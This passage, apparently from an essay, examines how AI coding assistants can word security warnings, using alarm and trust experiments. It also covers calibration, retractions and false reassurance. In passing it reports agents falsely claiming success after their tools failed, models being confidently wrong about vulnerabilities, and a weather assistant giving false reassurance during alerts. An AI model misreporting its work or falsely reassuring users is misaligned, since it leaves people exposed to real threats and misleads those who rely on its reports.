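Students with graded alarms repaired fewer containers that had no fault, but they missed about as many faulty ones as the other group. They still showed a cry-wolf effect, ignoring more than half of all alerts, though the alerts they ignored were now mostly the ones least likely to be true.

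About 6 of the 34 yellow alerts were true, and students ignored nearly all 34. Ignoring them made sense in the experiment, because a missed fault lost the same two points as a needless repair, but it would be a mistake at the web shop. If a security flaw causes 40 hours of work, ignoring a warning that is 18% likely to be true adds about 7 hours of work on average.

Graded alarms work better if people can check them. In another experiment at the plant, Wiczorek and Manzey let some students inspect containers. Students with an ordinary alarm checked 92% of its alerts. Those with a graded alarm also checked 92% of the yellow alerts, but they obeyed 63% of the red ones without checking. They made about as few mistakes as the first group and had more time for their other task.

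Adding warning levels does not always work better than making an alarm stricter. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) compared graded alarms with an ordinary alarm that did not respond to weak signs of a fault. Students who used the strict alarm missed the fewest faults, even though the alarm itself missed the most by design.

The figures from the earlier plant experiment show how this can happen. An alarm that sounded only for the red and amber cases would go off 34 times and catch 23 of the 30 faults, so people who answered every alert would miss 7. The sensitive alarm caught 29 faults, but students answered only 38 of its 68 alerts. If they couldn't tell which alerts were true, they would have repaired about 16 faulty containers and missed about 14.

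This is a good argument for holding back an assistant's weakest warnings if developers can't check them. The argument is weaker if they can, because they may find a real flaw that an assistant would not have mentioned if it held those warnings back.

In two experiments, the extra alarm levels did not help. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit for student pilots. The graded alert seemed to speed up their responses when steering was easy and slow them down when it was hard, the opposite of what Sorkin's team had found. In Zhou's *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (2026), students searched X-ray images of bags with software that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. At 90%, they did worse with graded alarms than with ordinary ones, and worse than the software alone. Only six students worked at each level of accuracy, so this may be chance. But it is plausible that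 people sometimes overrule a good system because its alarms indicate a little doubt.

### Which figure to give

An assistant could also put a number on its warning, but there are several ways to describe the same accuracy. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared three of them. Sixty students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre of a screen, while an automatic detector looked for people in photos from simulated drones. To check the photos themselves, students had to leave the steering display. Each student learned one kind of accuracy figure. For the less accurate of the two detectors in the experiment, these were:

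| Kind of figure | When there is an alarm or a threat | When there is silence or no threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictive values** | 54% of alarms are true | 92% of silences are correct |
| **Detection rates** | The detector catches 87% of threats | It correctly passes 69% of harmless cases |
| **Overall accuracy** | 74% of all its judgements are correct | |

The predictive values show that this detector's silence is more trustworthy than its alarms, though the detection rates could make people think the opposite. Converting detection rates into predictive values requires Bayes' rule and the base rate, which users may not know.

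Students who knew the predictive values or the overall accuracy scored better than those who knew the detection rates. Schuler reanalyzed the data and found the clearest difference in how students responded when the detector gave no alarm. With the less accurate detector, those who knew the predictive values accepted the lack of an alarm without checking about 83% of the time, compared with 38% for those who knew the detection rates. Which figures students knew made no clear difference to how often they obeyed alarms.

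When an AI assistant warns a developer about a possible injection flaw, it should say what share of such warnings have been true, rather than "this check catches 90% of injection flaws."

People who get no reliability figure may draw opposite conclusions from the same experience. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, gave 41 people a detector whose alarms were true 70% of the time. In the last quarter of the session, 16 people obeyed more than 90% of alarms without checking, and 15 did so for fewer than 10%. Some of those 15 may have been checking the alarms rather than ignoring them.

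Giving people the figure does not always change this. In a follow-up with 78 people, Schuler gave one group the predictive values as percentages, another group the same values as frequencies, and a third group no figures. All three groups acted on about 30% of alarms without checking at first and about 55% by the end. But they saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could work out the detector's accuracy themselves. Developers often don't find out whether a warning was true, so they probably need the figure more.

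### How readers respond to explanations and stated confidence

A language model's text can sound much more certain than the model's internal probabilities justify. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) summarises several studies of how readers respond. Steyvers et al. compared users' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, and found that users overestimated its accuracy when it gave its usual explanations. Kim et al. found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

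Palod and colleagues then tested explanations that included reasons to doubt the answer. They gave high school graduates eight exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too hard for most of them. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The participants were in five groups of 25, and the table shows the share of answers each group accepted, calculated from the published scores.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
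|---|---|---|
| **The answer only** | 61% | 53% |
| **The answer and an argument for it** | 75% | 58% |
| **The answer and arguments for and against it** | 68% | 47% |
| **The answer and the model's full reasoning** | 76% | 55% |
| **The answer and a summary of the reasoning** | 65% | 52% |

Seeing an argument for the answer made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Seeing arguments on both sides led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The researchers conclude that only the two-sided version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who saw the full reasoning judged just as many answers correctly (60%). The groups were so small that all of these differences could be due to chance, so the experiment only weakly supports giving the best reason to doubt a security warning alongside the warning itself.

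Zhang et al., as summarized by Palod and colleagues, found that confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions. If ten warnings each have a confidence score of 60% and six are true, the developer still needs evidence about each piece of code to tell which six.

Careful wording may also have little effect on someone who is sure the code is safe. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement and less because they underrated the AI. The researchers recommend letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about and passing the rest to people, along with its prediction. Giving people the AI's predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases.

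Under this policy, a coding assistant could settle clear cases itself, leaving developers more time for doubtful ones. This is riskier in security, where a confident dismissal can hide a real flaw, as nearly happened with the lcms2 bug.

### Whether models know when they are unsure

Statements of doubt are useful only if the model is wrong more often when it expresses doubt. Xiong et al. (also summarised by Palod and colleagues) found that models asked to state their confidence were often overconfident, particularly on tasks that needed specialised knowledge. Security review also needs specialised knowledge.

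A model that often expresses uncertainty is not necessarily better at detecting its own errors. It may correctly flag a date as uncertain but fail to detect that it has misread a function.

There is less evidence about security claims. The false OpenSSL finding and the rejected "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl show that models can be confidently wrong about security, but measuring calibration requires many claims with stated probabilities and a reliable way to check each one.

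A software team could collect its own data on how often the assistant's warnings are right by having developers check a random sample and record the results. The team could then compare those results with the assistant's stated confidence. For each kind of warning, the assistant could then give the measured rate instead of its own estimate.

Even well-calibrated labels can fail to show developers which warnings to check first. The web shop's assistant gives 59 warnings a year, of which 9 are true. If it marked every warning "15% likely", it would be well calibrated, but all the warnings would look equally urgent. Suppose it marked 10 warnings "likely", of which 7 were true, and 49 "possible", of which 2 were true. A developer with five hours to spare could check the 10 likely ones and find 7 flaws, compared with typically 1 or 2 in ten warnings picked at random.

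Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, suggest that security tools correct their confidence scores and recommend a decision based on how bad each mistake would be. They count a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so their system recommends escalating any alert with at least a 9% chance of being an attack. An analyst who saw only "9%" might well close such an alert.

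The researchers tested this on a public set of network traffic records, with fixed rules in place of analysts. One rule escalated alerts with a raw score of at least 70%, and another escalated those with a corrected probability of at least 9%. The second rule missed fewer attacks and greatly reduced the total penalty. This is unsurprising, because low thresholds do better under this penalty and the researchers assumed that analysts who saw raw scores would wait for 70%. They also added a safety rule that escalates alerts with a probability near 50%, but at these penalties the main rule already escalates all of them.

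The simulation can't show how confidence scores affect real analysts, and Chowdhury and Tanvir only propose a study with people. But their idea of attaching a recommendation to each score seems sensible.

### The search-page warning, rewritten

Suppose the web shop's assistant had written: "Critical: SQL injection in the order search. An attacker can read every customer's orders. Fix this immediately." This warning presents a guess as a fact and gives the developer no quick way to check it.

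The assistant should first read any other code it needs and try to reproduce the flaw. Suppose it can't, because the function that builds the database command is in a shared library that it has no access to. It could then write:

| Part of the warning | Wording |
|---|---|
| **Observed** | Line 48 of the search page passes the customer's text to the function run_query. |
| **Inferred** | If run_query pastes this text into the database command, an outsider could change the command. |
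| **Not checked** | This review did not include the shared library that contains run_query. |
| **Likelihood** | Of the last 59 warnings like this one, 9 were true. |
| **Severity** | High if the flaw is real, because an outsider could read every customer's orders. |
| **Quickest test** | Open run_query and see whether it sends the text as a separate parameter. If it does, dismiss this warning. This should take about two minutes. |

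If the assistant separates what it observed from what it inferred, the developer can check the observation in seconds. If line 48 does not contain that function, something is wrong with the warning. Some evidence suggests that a fixed structure also makes agents more honest. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) summarises a test in which agents whose tools had failed falsely reported success 22.8% of the time. An instruction to be open about failures reduced this to 9.3%, and a "structured evidence contract" reduced it to 0.8%. The test did not measure whether readers made better decisions, so the claim that a fixed structure helps them do so rests on judgement.

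Listing what the assistant has not checked gives the developer the best reason to doubt the warning. The experiment by Palod and colleagues weakly supports this. The list also seems useful because it shows the developer what to test, but no experiment has measured how much it helps with security warnings.

The likelihood figure has the best support, because that kind of figure helped people most in the experiment by Du and colleagues. It should come from warnings that people have checked, not from the model's estimate of its own accuracy. With only 59 past warnings, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 27%. If the team has no record, the assistant should say that the rate is unknown.

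Separating severity from likelihood is mostly a matter of judgement. A label such as "medium risk" could describe an unlikely disaster or a probable nuisance, and the developer should treat these differently. How the assistant words severity also matters, as the cancer and tissue versions of Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment showed. If an assistant calls every finding critical, the developer may check more of them at first but will soon learn that the word means little.

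The quick test is probably the most useful part, because people in the plant experiments kept checking unreliable alarms when they could. It also makes the exact likelihood less important. If the flaw would cause 40 hours of work, a two-minute check is worthwhile even if only 1 warning in 1,000 is true. However, the test covers only this route into the database.

The same approach can help someone with no technical skills. If an assistant suspects that a message that appears to come from the user's bank is a scam, it could write that the link leads to an address the bank doesn't normally use, that it can't tell who sent the message, and that the user can check by calling the number on their bank card. This is more useful than "78% likely to be phishing", because the user can act on it without understanding how phishing works.

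Six parts may be too many to read every time. The assistant could show the likelihood, severity and test first, and let the developer open the rest. Nobody has tested the whole format, so a company that adopts it should compare it with its old warnings, using both planted flaws and false reports.

### How to retract a warning

If the assistant later gets access to the shared library and finds that run_query uses parameters, it should retract its warning. It could write, "The warning about SQL injection in the order search was wrong. The function run_query sends the search text as a separate parameter. If you rewrote the search because of this warning, you can restore the earlier version."

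A retraction of a false warning should give the developer a reason they can check and tell them what to undo. It should go to everyone who received the warning, and the assistant should count the warning as false when it next states how many of its warnings were true.

How quickly an agent retracts a false warning probably matters. In the memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, wrong advice reduced trust less if people still got the final answer right. A false warning may therefore do less damage if the agent retracts it before the developer rewrites the search.

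A retraction may still lower trust, because it tells people about a mistake they might not have noticed. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who never learned that their advisor was wrong kept trusting it. A company that wants high trust ratings therefore has a reason to drop false warnings without telling users. Its users would then overestimate how often the warnings are true, and some would keep needless changes to their code.

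It is less clear how to win trust back. In the simple model above, trust returns only as people see more true warnings, and an apology makes no difference. The recovery at curl is consistent with this, since the team's opinion of AI reports improved after the reports did. An explanation could speed up recovery if it describes a real change. If the assistant used to misread run_query because it couldn't open the library, and now it can, its old record doesn't reliably predict whether its next warning about that function will be correct. No one has tested whether developers would see it this way.

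A retraction can also be wrong. If the assistant withdraws a warning just because the developer asks "Are you sure?", neither of them has learned anything about the code. The assistant should retract a warning only when it has new evidence or finds an error in its reasoning, and it should say which. Otherwise, it should say again what it hasn't checked and suggest the same test.

### Doubt that people stop noticing

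One objection to stating doubt is that readers will soon ignore it. If the phrase "may be vulnerable" appears in all 59 warnings, it doesn't help anyone choose among them. Readers would probably stop noticing a stock phrase, as they do with warnings that always look the same.

Developers will probably keep noticing specific doubts for longer than general ones, because specific doubts differ from one warning to the next. "This review did not include the shared library", for example, is about one particular warning. The assistant should also leave out doubts that would not change what the developer does. If it has reproduced the flaw on a copy of the shop, it should say so plainly, without adding that language models sometimes make mistakes.

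Words such as "possible" and "likely" are more useful if they have a fixed meaning. In the plant experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, the yellow message described the product as "potentially" faulty and the amber one as "probably" faulty. The students had learned that these words meant an 18% and a 50% chance of a fault. Without fixed meanings, one developer may take "possible" to mean 5% and another 40%.

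A more serious objection is that people will use the doubt as a reason to dismiss a real threat. The students ignored 33 of 34 yellow alerts, which suggests that this could happen. In the example with 49 "possible" warnings, 2 are true. If ignoring a true warning led to 40 hours of work, ignoring all 49 would lead to 80 hours. Checking them at half an hour each would take under 25 hours, so a team that treated "possible" as "safe to ignore" would lose more time than it saved.

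The assistant can reduce this risk by recommending an action as well as stating its doubt, for example "probably a false alarm, but worth a two-minute check". It could also save weak warnings for a weekly list, so that they don't interrupt anyone and the developer can check them together. At two minutes each, testing the year's 49 warnings would take less than two hours. If a warning would take much longer to test and the possible damage is small, the assistant should leave it out.

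### False reassurance

An assistant that tries too hard to avoid false alarms may tell people they are safe when they aren't. This false reassurance is probably worse than failing to warn them, because someone who is told their code is safe has less reason to check it than someone who is told nothing.

Fadurudeen first compared a weather assistant with a simpler baseline in Tucson, Arizona, during a flash flood warning. The baseline had only the season and current conditions as data, and its answer stated that there were no active alerts. Fadurudeen then ran a full test, replaying 69 cases in which the National Weather Service had issued an alert and 32 in which it had not. The assistant ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Fadurudeen varied its instructions and whether it had access to the official alerts.

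| Version of the assistant | False reassurance during an alert | Some alarm when there was no alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Sees alerts, with the product's normal instructions** | 0% | 0% |
| **Sees alerts, with neutral instructions** | 0% | 87.5% |
| **Doesn't see alerts, with neutral instructions** | 37.7% | 96.9% |
| **Doesn't see alerts, but should admit this** | 44.9% | 100% |

The versions that couldn't see alerts were worse in both respects. They raised at least a minor alarm in nearly every case without an alert, but gave false reassurance in over a third of the cases with an alert. So designers can't prevent false reassurance just by making an assistant raise more alarms. The assistant needs information that distinguishes dangerous situations from safe ones.

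Telling the assistant to admit that it couldn't see alerts did not clearly help. The rise from 37.7% to 44.9% could be chance. However, only 12 of the 69 replies mentioned the missing information, possibly because the assistant had to fill in a form with fields for the main concern, its severity, the steps to take and its reasoning, but none for what it hadn't been able to check. A security warning with a required "not checked" field might do better.

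The normal instructions told the assistant to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency. When alert data was available, this helped remove the false alarms without causing false reassurance. The same instruction could be dangerous if the alert service failed and the assistant took the missing data to mean there were no alerts. The product partly guards against this by marking places outside the United States as unsupported instead of giving the model an empty list.

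The exact rates are uncertain. Fadurudeen built the assistant and alone rated its replies. Fadurudeen first found false reassurance in 6 of 66 replies from the normal version, and the count fell to zero only after Fadurudeen drew up more detailed categories. None of the alerts was of the most extreme kind, and the test used only one model.

Fadurudeen also cites Lim et al., who surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that worries about a cry-wolf effect from weather warnings may be exaggerated. Trainor et al. found that the share of false warnings in a county did not predict how many false alarms people thought there had been, but did predict how they responded. This mixed evidence doesn't justify withholding a warning about a serious threat merely to protect users' trust.

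If a coding assistant reads only the changed file for a web shop's search page and reports "no security problems found", the developer may think it checked the whole shop. It would be more honest to say, "I found no injection flaw in the search page. I did not check the login page or the shared library." If the assistant couldn't open the search page, it should say that it could not do the review.
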